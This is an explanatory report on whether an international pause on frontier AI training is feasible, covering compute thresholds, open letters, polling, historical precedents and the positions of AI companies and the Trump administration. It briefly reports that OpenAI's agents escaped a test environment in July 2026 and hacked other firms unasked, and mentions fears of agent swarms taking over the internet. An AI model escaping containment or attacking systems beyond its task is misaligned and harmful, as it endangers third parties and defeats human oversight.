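# An international compute pause on frontier AI: how feasible it is and how long it would take

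## What would an international compute pause be, and what stages would it pass through?

An international compute pause is an agreement among states to temporarily stop training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Researchers and campaigners have drafted versions of one, and since 2023 tens of thousands of people have signed open letters asking for something like it. Supporters mostly want more time for research on keeping powerful AI systems under human control and for governments to write rules. During a pause, people could keep using existing models, and most AI work could continue. The pause would restrict the training of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so it would affect the small number of companies that build them.

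### Training runs, FLOP and chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is a computation on data that produces or improves a model. In the main part of a typical run, the computer takes a passage of text, uses the model to predict the next fragment, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments.

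All of this is done with multiplications and additions. Each one is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total number of FLOP is the size of the training run. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a six followed by 24 zeros).

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, with a capital S, which measures speed in operations per second. Large training runs are hard to do with only a few chips because each chip is too slow. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. At that lower speed, the run just described would take one chip almost 500 years and ten thousand chips about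 two and a half weeks.

Proposals for a pause usually target compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, mainly because it depends on physical chips that can be monitored and controlled. Progress in AI also depends on data and algorithms, but an algorithm can be sent by email, while ten thousand specialised chips fill a building and draw a great deal of electricity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models by their training compute. It repeats other researchers' description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and anyone can count them. The chips also come from only a few companies. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*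 (Goldstein, 2026) names Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the leading designers, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominating manufacture.

Compute is also a rough proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, although this is an observed pattern and could fail. Algorithmic improvements already weaken the proxy by letting developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP, so any fixed limit becomes less effective over time.

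### A pause and its near relations

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. In a compute pause, several countries halt all training runs above the threshold and expect to lift the halt later. A compute cap also limits the size of training runs, but it has no planned end. An inspector would see little difference between the two on any given day. A permanent ban goes further than either because it prohibits a kind of AI forever, however developers build it.

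The word "pause" can cover halts of very different lengths. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt until developers can proceed safely, which they say could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, accepts that controlling such systems may be impossible, and says that in that case nobody should ever train them. A pause on those terms could become a ban without anyone deciding on one. Length affects feasibility because a government that would accept a six-month pause may well refuse a thirty-year one, while inspectors would need much the same powers for both.

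A conditional pause starts only if tests show something alarming. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes such a scheme for AI companies, triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues propose a similar scheme for states, a treaty that would give a network of government AI safety institutes the authority to pause development above a compute threshold if they found the risks unacceptable. This approach is attractive because governments need not agree today on how dangerous AI is, though they would have to agree on which test results would trigger a pause. The tests are also immature, and Scholefield and colleagues note that evaluators cannot yet certify any model as safe.

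Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He uses the term to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

A company can also pause on its own, but this binds no one else and the company can end the pause whenever it chooses. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other firms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

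### From a letter to laboratories to talk of pacing

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published days later, stressed that the pause would not apply to AI research in general or to products already on the market.

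OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it. The laboratories did not pause, and no government stepped in. The signatories had asked for a verifiable pause that included all key actors, but the letter contained no mechanism for either. Looking back from 2026, Amodei objects instead that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. Amodei does not think this is still true of current models.

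PauseAI directed the request to states instead of companies. As of October 2024, its proposal called for leaders to hold a summit with the primary goal of a treaty signed by all members of the United Nations. The treaty would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to approve large training runs and the release of new models.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with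 political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice; the institute's website has since shown more than 134,000 names. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, whereas the 2023 letter had sought a temporary pause. By the definitions above, the proposal is somewhere between a ban and a pause, because it includes conditions for lifting the prohibition. The statement specifies no compute threshold or date.

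The vocabulary softened in 2026. In June, Anthropic still wrote of an option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and a critical commentary, Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), treated this as a revival of the old idea. By late July, the term had become "pacing". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a statement in which employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the employees did not ask for a stop or a pause.

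In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the letter's wording was well chosen, because people could sign it without believing that the time to slow down had come. The wording drew wider support by requesting less. Amodei wants a slowdown but rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Even so, governments that wanted to pace one another would need tools to measure and check AI training, and a pause would need the same tools.

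### Why countries would want to stop together, and why they might not

The main argument for making a pause international is that no country wants to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expect a pause agreed between the United States and China, but not enforced elsewhere, to last longer before the next competitor closes the gap, probably within a couple of years. PauseAI thinks individual countries should pause now, but concedes that nobody can expect them to give up a competitive advantage for long while others carry on. The employees who signed the July statement described the same pressure on "each company—and country".

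Two rivals may both prefer a joint halt to a joint race, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so without a binding arrangement both continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty is meant to change that incentive by penalizing a side that continues while the other has stopped, or by making it useless to do so.

The main doubt about that same step is that a rival may sign and then train in secret, and the reward for doing so grows as others comply. Anthropic raised this objection to its own suggestion in its June report, *When AI builds itself*. Goldstein quotes the report's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues during a pause "could inherit the lead". Goldstein adds that a global pause is impossible without China and doubts that China would join in good faith. In Scientific American's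 *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of any slowdown at zero, arguing that Elon Musk would never agree to one.

Scher and colleagues assume that the parties to an agreement will distrust one another, so they propose verification, which means checking that each party complies. They argue that checks are practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. This conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's remark about missile silos, because the two claims are mostly about different things. A large collection of chips is hard to hide, but its use is much easier to disguise, since a data centre that trains a new model can look from outside like one that answers customers' questions. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuing physical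 access to the chips. Whether rival powers would admit these inspectors is as much a political question as a technical one.

### The four stages

A pause would have to pass through four stages: support among the public and policy-makers, design of the rules and checks, negotiation, and then ratification and enforcement.

Support for a pause has to be strong enough that governments will accept its considerable drawbacks. Scher and colleagues say their proposed agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Polls are one sign of support, but negotiators also need an instruction from their head of government to bargain and some confidence that the legislature will accept the result.

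The design stage must give negotiators a text precise enough to argue over and methods of checking compliance that work. Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the task into setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and stress that each part depends on the others. Without clear rules, for instance, an inspector can't tell what counts as a violation. The text is further along than the verification methods. Scher and colleagues have already published a full draft agreement, while some of the devices that would monitor chips from within are still to be developed.

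During negotiation, particular governments turn a draft into a text they sign, and the number of governments matters a lot. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China and bring in the rest over time. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, also thinks those two would be enough to start. Two governments can probably agree faster than nearly two hundred, but they then have to deal with all the countries they left out.

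In the last stage, the treaty becomes legally binding and governments start enforcing it. A government that signs a treaty normally approves the text and signals that it intends to join, but does not yet take on the main obligations. It formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, which often requires the legislature's approval. For a treaty in the full constitutional sense, an American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The treaty enters into force, and so binds its parties, once it meets the condition set in its text. This is commonly a certain number of ratifications, sometimes including those of particular countries. Enforcement requires officials to locate the chips, inspectors to start work, and governments to be ready to act against a violator.

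These stages need not happen in strict order. Design has been ahead of support for several years, and the July signatories were in effect asking for more design work in advance. Negotiators can still change a threshold that the designers proposed. Governments could begin counting the chips in their own countries before any treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues outline a staged version of their agreement that builds up from present conditions. Some steps do have a fixed order, because a legislature cannot approve an unfinished text and foreign inspectors cannot enter a data centre without the host government's permission. Support comes first but has to last through all the other stages, because legislators may vote on ratification years after the public alarm that started the talks.

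## Does the public support a pause, and does that support move governments?

Most Americans support a pause on advanced AI when pollsters ask about it directly, but most choose a milder option, such as mandatory safety standards, when pollsters also offer one. Support for slowing AI down is therefore much wider than support for stopping it. It is less clear whether either kind of support changes what governments do, because people can agree with a policy without basing their vote on it, and large majorities often don't get the laws they want.

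### Polls since 2023

The first polls followed the open letter of March 2023. That April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults, and 51% favoured pausing the development of large-scale AI systems. YouGov put American support for a six-month pause at 58 to 61%. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, found 61% support.

Support was somewhat higher in polls from 2025 and 2026, at around two thirds. The survey company Verasight found that 67% of American adults surveyed favoured a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*). Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, polled 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute (2025), and just under two thirds backed an immediate pause until developers prove that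 advanced AI is safe.

In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a new bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of those polled supported the bill, as did 63% of Republicans.

The rise in support since 2023 may be real, but the questions also changed. Recent ones tie the pause to a condition, such as regulation or proof of safety, which people may accept more easily than a fixed six-month halt. Verasight also told respondents that some experts had proposed the idea. Data for Progress asked about the pause and the ban together, so respondents couldn't support one without the other.

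Many more polls ask only whether AI is moving too fast. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of American adults thought so in February 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64% among 2,140 adults polled in late September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. Pew recorded 16% of people as unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to almost everyone. The results therefore differ more among people who gave an opinion, with about 75% saying "too fast" in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. The parties also differed more on this question than on the September bill, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly.

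Almost all of this polling is American. In Britain, YouGov polled more than 2,300 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of those polled, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. The European Union's main recent survey on AI, a Eurobarometer published in February 2025, was about the workplace. It found that 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively, though 84% wanted careful management to protect workers' privacy. This is some evidence that Europeans want rules, but it doesn't show whether they want a pause.

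### How the alternative on offer changes the answer

The clearest test of wording is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of likely voters. The institute asked respondents to choose between pairs of policies, each presented with a counterargument. One policy would bar AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The institute calls this a ban, but it is a pause by the definitions used earlier. It easily beat no regulation but lost to mandatory safety standards by 45 points.

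The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. More people chose slowing down than stopping. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

| Halt on offer | Alternative | Poll of Americans | For the halt | For the alternative |
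|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause until stronger regulations | Oppose it | Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | 67% | 16% |
| Pause on advanced AI plus a ban on superintelligence | Oppose it | Data for Progress, September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | 68% | 25% |
| Bar more powerful systems until proven safe | No regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 63% | 17% |
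| Bar more powerful systems until proven safe | Mandatory safety standards | Same survey | 21% | 66% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down (one of three other options) | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | 30% | 47% |

The institute concludes that people who chose the ban over no regulation were mostly objecting to unregulated AI. Answers to its questions about local data centres support this reading. 57% wanted to ban data centres from their area when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38% supported the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre with safety and job protections.

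Even so, 21% probably understates support for a pause. The survey described the standards option as including measures to stop AI from evading human control, without a halt to development. Those measures would provide most of what supporters hope to gain from a pause. People who want a pause and people who want regulation disagree about whether any standard can prevent AI from evading control, but the survey's wording assumed that standards could. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That figure probably overstates support, because people tend to agree with a reasonable statement that mentions no drawbacks.

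Mentioning slower progress lowers support in some polls but not in others. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) found that 79% of voters wanted AI companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them, but only 57% wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress. In Quinnipiac's September poll, however, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The phrase "government oversight" may have put off more people than the prospect of delay. Requiring proof of safety before release is also a weaker demand than a compute pause, because a company could keep training larger models as long as it did not release them.

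A ban on superintelligence has about as much public support as a conditional pause. In a Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

Officials who oppose slowing down usually cite China, and pollsters have tested a version of that argument. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favored careful development to manage risks, and two in ten favored rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports similar AP-NORC results. About eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI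 under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

Neither pollster asked whether the United States should stop even if China does not. A voter could choose "careful development" and still expect the country to stay ahead, because that option still involves development. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that international cooperation is less popular than domestic rules. Coordinating with allies on standards got 55% support with 26% opposed, compared with 71% support for mandatory safety tests before release. An agreement with China would presumably get less support than one with allies.

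### How much the issue weighs with voters

Salience is the weight people give an issue when they decide how to vote. Polls about AI make its salience easy to overestimate, because the pollster has already brought the subject up. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, 72% of Americans agreed that AI was one of the most important issues in the world. But when Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI. YouGov found that more people were worried about nuclear weapons, world war, climate change and pandemics as threats to humanity than about AI.

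By 2026 AI seemed to matter more to voters. In May, almost eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because of its risks. But respondents to these questions still didn't have to weigh AI against prices or health care, as they would in an election.

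An issue can matter to politicians even if few voters rank it first. Few Americans name Medicare or Social Security as the country's biggest problem, yet politicians are very reluctant to cut either. But people who rely on those programmes would notice a cut within weeks, while almost nobody would directly notice that a company had started or cancelled a large training run.

The public also worries mostly about harms other than AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but when people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found 79% concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, although voters did not see those losses as an immediate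 threat. A politician could respond to the concern about jobs with retraining money or limits on layoffs, without restricting frontier training.

Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. This may help a pause, since opinion has not yet hardened along party lines, but it also leaves voters who want a pause with no obvious party to vote for.

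### From opinion to policy

In the best-known study of whether American public opinion changes policy, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) found that the preferences of average citizens had an independent effect close to zero, while those of affluent people and organised interests had substantial effects. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that appeared in national surveys from 1981 to 2002. For each one, they estimated support among middle-income people and people near the top of the income distribution, measured what interest groups wanted, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. They then put all three influences into one statistical model to separate their effects. Even changes that about 80% of the public wanted were adopted only 43% of the time.

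In Gilens and Page's model, average citizens often got what they wanted, but only because affluent people usually wanted the same thing. This frequent agreement makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence, and two re-analyses published in 2015 argue that Gilens and Page failed to do so. Peter Enns found that where the groups' preferences differ, policy still largely follows what middle-income people want. Omar Bashir found that policies were adopted at similar rates whether the strong support came from average earners or the affluent, and argued that the original method was poor at detecting public influence.

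If Gilens and Page are right, the position of AI companies and their investors matters far more to the chances of a pause than public opinion does. If the critics are right, a two-thirds majority has some influence, but existing policy would still be hard to change, as the 43% figure shows on either reading. Neither reading helps much in predicting a treaty, because an American majority can't make the Chinese government sign.

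The record on AI so far better fits the pessimistic reading. The share of Americans who say the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a similar share, 65%, in early 2026, with little difference between the parties. Yet Mousicos reported at the end of October that no federal AI law had followed.

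Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill that Data for Progress tested on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Majority support in the polls had not led many others to do the same.

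Data centres are the main exception. In late 2025 Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on building them, and most Democrats asked about the idea at the time rejected it. By August 2026 candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). The same article reports that leading Democrats avoided the question of pausing AI itself.

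Polls show similar levels of opposition to local data centres and support for pausing advanced AI. YouGov (2026) found 60% opposed to a data centre in their own community and 24% in favour, which is no stronger than the support for a pause. Unlike a pause, a data centre has neighbours, who worry about their electricity bills and can turn up at a council meeting.

Legislation has moved more slowly than candidates. In March 2026 lawmakers in about a dozen states were considering construction bans lasting from a few months to several years, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported little sign that the strictest proposals would pass. A ban in one state may also just move construction to another, which would satisfy nearby residents without reducing the computation available for training.

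### Public opinion in China

Chinese citizens cannot vote out their national government, but officials do monitor public opinion, especially online. Scholars often say this is because a government without competitive elections has to justify its rule through results, above all rising living standards. The Chinese government sometimes gives way to public anger. In November 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread to several cities, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions, although the economic cost and the spread of the virus were also pushing it to do so.

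There is little sign of comparable pressure over AI. In a 2021 survey by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, 56% of Chinese respondents thought AI would be beneficial and 13% thought it would be harmful. The survey predates ChatGPT and had no question specifically about human extinction, so it is weak evidence about a pause. If people in China mainly associate AI with growth, public opinion could make a pause less likely. A Chinese decision to pause would more likely start with the leadership's own view of the risk than with public pressure.

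### Trigger events

A shock can change both opinion and policy much faster than a campaign. Bill Moyer, an American activist who studied how social movements succeed, used the term "trigger event" for a highly publicised incident that makes a social problem vivid to the public. People who think a pause is feasible often cite German nuclear power and genetically modified food in Europe as examples.

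On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Only a few months earlier, Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of Germany's reactors. Within days of the accident it suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline. Later that month the Greens won enough votes to lead a state government for the first time, in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for nearly six decades. At the end of June parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023 after a short delay during the energy crisis.

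In 2010 polls, most Germans already opposed extending the lives of the country's nuclear reactors. This is hard to reconcile with a figure cited by advocates of a pause, that German opposition to nuclear power rose from 31% to 73% within a year. They attribute the two percentages to a study of media coverage and opinion by Dorothee Arlt and Jens Wolling, but the percentages may come from questions that are not comparable. Germany also had an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s and had passed its first phase-out law in 2002. The Fukushima accident seems to have prompted the government to do what a majority already wanted, and parliament could act within four months partly because it was returning to an earlier policy.

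Nuclear plants supplied about a fifth of Germany's electricity, and estimates of the cost of closing them range from €18 billion to €250 billion. A government will evidently accept large losses when voters are frightened enough. But far more money is at stake in AI. The electricity the plants produced in 2011 was worth roughly $21 billion, whereas in October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion. A year's output isn't directly comparable to a company's valuation, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference. Many pension funds and ordinary savers also own shares in the companies a pause would hurt.

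The European case is closer in form to a pause. Opposition to genetically modified food grew in nearly every EU country during the 1990s, when people had other reasons to distrust the authorities on health. The British government admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected humans, and in 1999 dioxin turned up in Belgian chicken feed. Neither scandal involved genetic modification, but both damaged trust because officials had told people that their food was safe.

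In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops, without passing a law to do so. A group of member states announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing, and approvals resumed in 2004, once those rules were in place. The halt lasted more than five years and was roughly what Verasight's respondents said they wanted for AI, a halt until stronger regulations exist. The largest seed company of the 1990s was worth around $47 billion, so again much less money was at stake than with AI.

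European shoppers also lost little, since unmodified food cost about the same and the first modified crops mainly benefited farmers. A pause on AI, by contrast, would make hundreds of millions of users wait for better models.

AI has already had incidents that could have served as triggers, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Quinnipiac asked people in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the result hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. Perhaps the incidents did too little visible damage. During the Fukushima disaster, television viewers saw a reactor building explode and tens of thousands of people leave their homes, and the AI incidents of 2026 produced no comparable scenes. The poll question may also have been too general to pick up a change in views about loss of control.

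In both historical cases, one country or bloc could act on its own, even though France kept its reactors running next door and American farmers went on planting modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European halt at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but the halt had not put Europe in danger. A country that stops training frontier models alone still faces the risks from everyone else's models. An accident that frightened only Americans could therefore lead to an American law but no treaty. Oliver Guest, an AI governance researcher, uses the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which an audience is worried enough about extreme AI risk for extreme measures to become possible. An international pause would probably need such a moment in both Washington and Beijing, close enough together that the first government was still willing to act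 when the second was ready.

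## Have policy-makers and AI companies come round to restraint?

The heads of several leading AI companies now say AI is advancing too fast, and one of them wants a law that would let the government stop a training run. The Trump administration has responded with voluntary commitments. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has asked for an international halt, so most of the people who have changed their minds since 2023 are not in a position to negotiate one.

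### The risk awareness moment

Oliver Guest developed the idea of a risk awareness moment in a 2023 study of whether the United States and China could agree to restrict dangerous training runs. The term always refers to a particular group, because researchers may become alarmed years before ministers do. Guest preferred it to the more common "warning shot" because that phrase suggests one sudden event, and concern can also build gradually. Such a moment makes extreme measures possible but does not guarantee them, since officials might understand the danger and still decide that the benefits of AI are worth it.

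The agreement Guest had in mind would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful AI that its developers can't control, let inspectors into data centres, and stop exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. Guest thought governments would not accept such burdens in ordinary times. Policy elites (the officials and advisers who shape a government's decisions) in at least one of the two countries would first have to become very worried, and the general public probably would too.

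One country's alarm may be enough, because a worried government can offer the other concessions on another matter, such as trade, in return for joining. Diplomats call these concessions side payments. Guest still thought an agreement much more achievable if both countries were worried, and expected them to become alarmed at about the same time, since both would see the same accidents. Guest put the chance at about 70% that alarm among American policy elites would be matched in China within a year.

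Guest gave serious negotiations only about a 40% chance, even with alarm in both countries and determined campaigning. That figure is the product of two guesses, a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on the agreement they wanted and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would then follow.

A report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also from 2023, estimated the chance that such a moment had already arrived among policy elites at 44% for the United States. Its estimate for China is 54% in the summary and 57% in the main text, probably by mistake. The estimate was higher for China than for the United States because of warnings that a Chinese diplomat and a scientific adviser had given at the United Nations, China's existing rules for algorithms, and the view that an authoritarian government can impose new restrictions more easily.

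The author then considered a world in which the moment had not yet come, and estimated a 60% chance that it would come by 2026. If that estimate applies only to such a world, the two estimates for the United States together imply about a 78% chance that a moment would have come by 2026. All these numbers are one author's judgements, and another author could reasonably have halved them. They are also hard to check, because nobody can observe that an extreme measure has become possible until somebody seriously tries to take it.

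The Bristol report named developments that might bring the moment about: serious incidents with AI agents, large leaps in capability, prominent people calling for moratoriums, and senior legislators hearing about the risk directly from experts. At least the first three had happened by the autumn of 2026, so that year is a reasonable test of the forecast.

### What the companies asked for

Chief executives and chief scientists were among the first to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' request for tools to slow development, published on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded a rival company. The signatories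 asked only for the option of slowing down later.

By September, some of the same people were saying the slowdown should come soon. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model days earlier and called it a "generational leap".

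Amodei published a call for a slowdown the same month. This was a change of mind, prompted by AI beginning to speed up the development of its own successors and by the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked firms that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet, and thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

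The September plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

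On 30 November Amodei went further and outlined a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model from the time they began training it or using it internally, and evaluators would work inside the companies. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) says in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic already waits 14 days in the same situation. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangerous abilities, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.

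Parekh, a technology commentator, calls this close to a licence to train. It is also close to a conditional pause, applied to one company at a time. Amodei still rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic view of safety more than he argues for it. Someone who doubted that developers can build AI safely, but accepted the rest of Amodei's account of the risks, would have a strong reason to want a pause.

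Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. The two men want shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, which developers would raise only as they prove that their safeguards work. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman propose no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement.

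### How the White House responded

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, answered Amodei's September essay within a day or so. According to the summary in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he replied that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Trump also rejected a slowdown, citing competition from China.

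Sacks is right that any company is free to train fewer models on its own, as OpenAI's pauses show. Slowing down together is harder, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Saunders points out that members of Congress had already drafted the kind of antitrust bill the companies wanted, but that the House leadership had scheduled a vote that week on who pays for data centres' electricity connections.

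Sacks later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to benefit an industry or its strongest member. The charge has some merit, since Anthropic could probably afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small competitor, and it already follows part of the plan. Karpf, who wants much tougher regulation than Sacks does, raises the related concern that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a power to block training would affect Anthropic's best models before almost anyone else's. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go beyond the federal law, whereas a company looking for convenient rules would normally want a single national standard.

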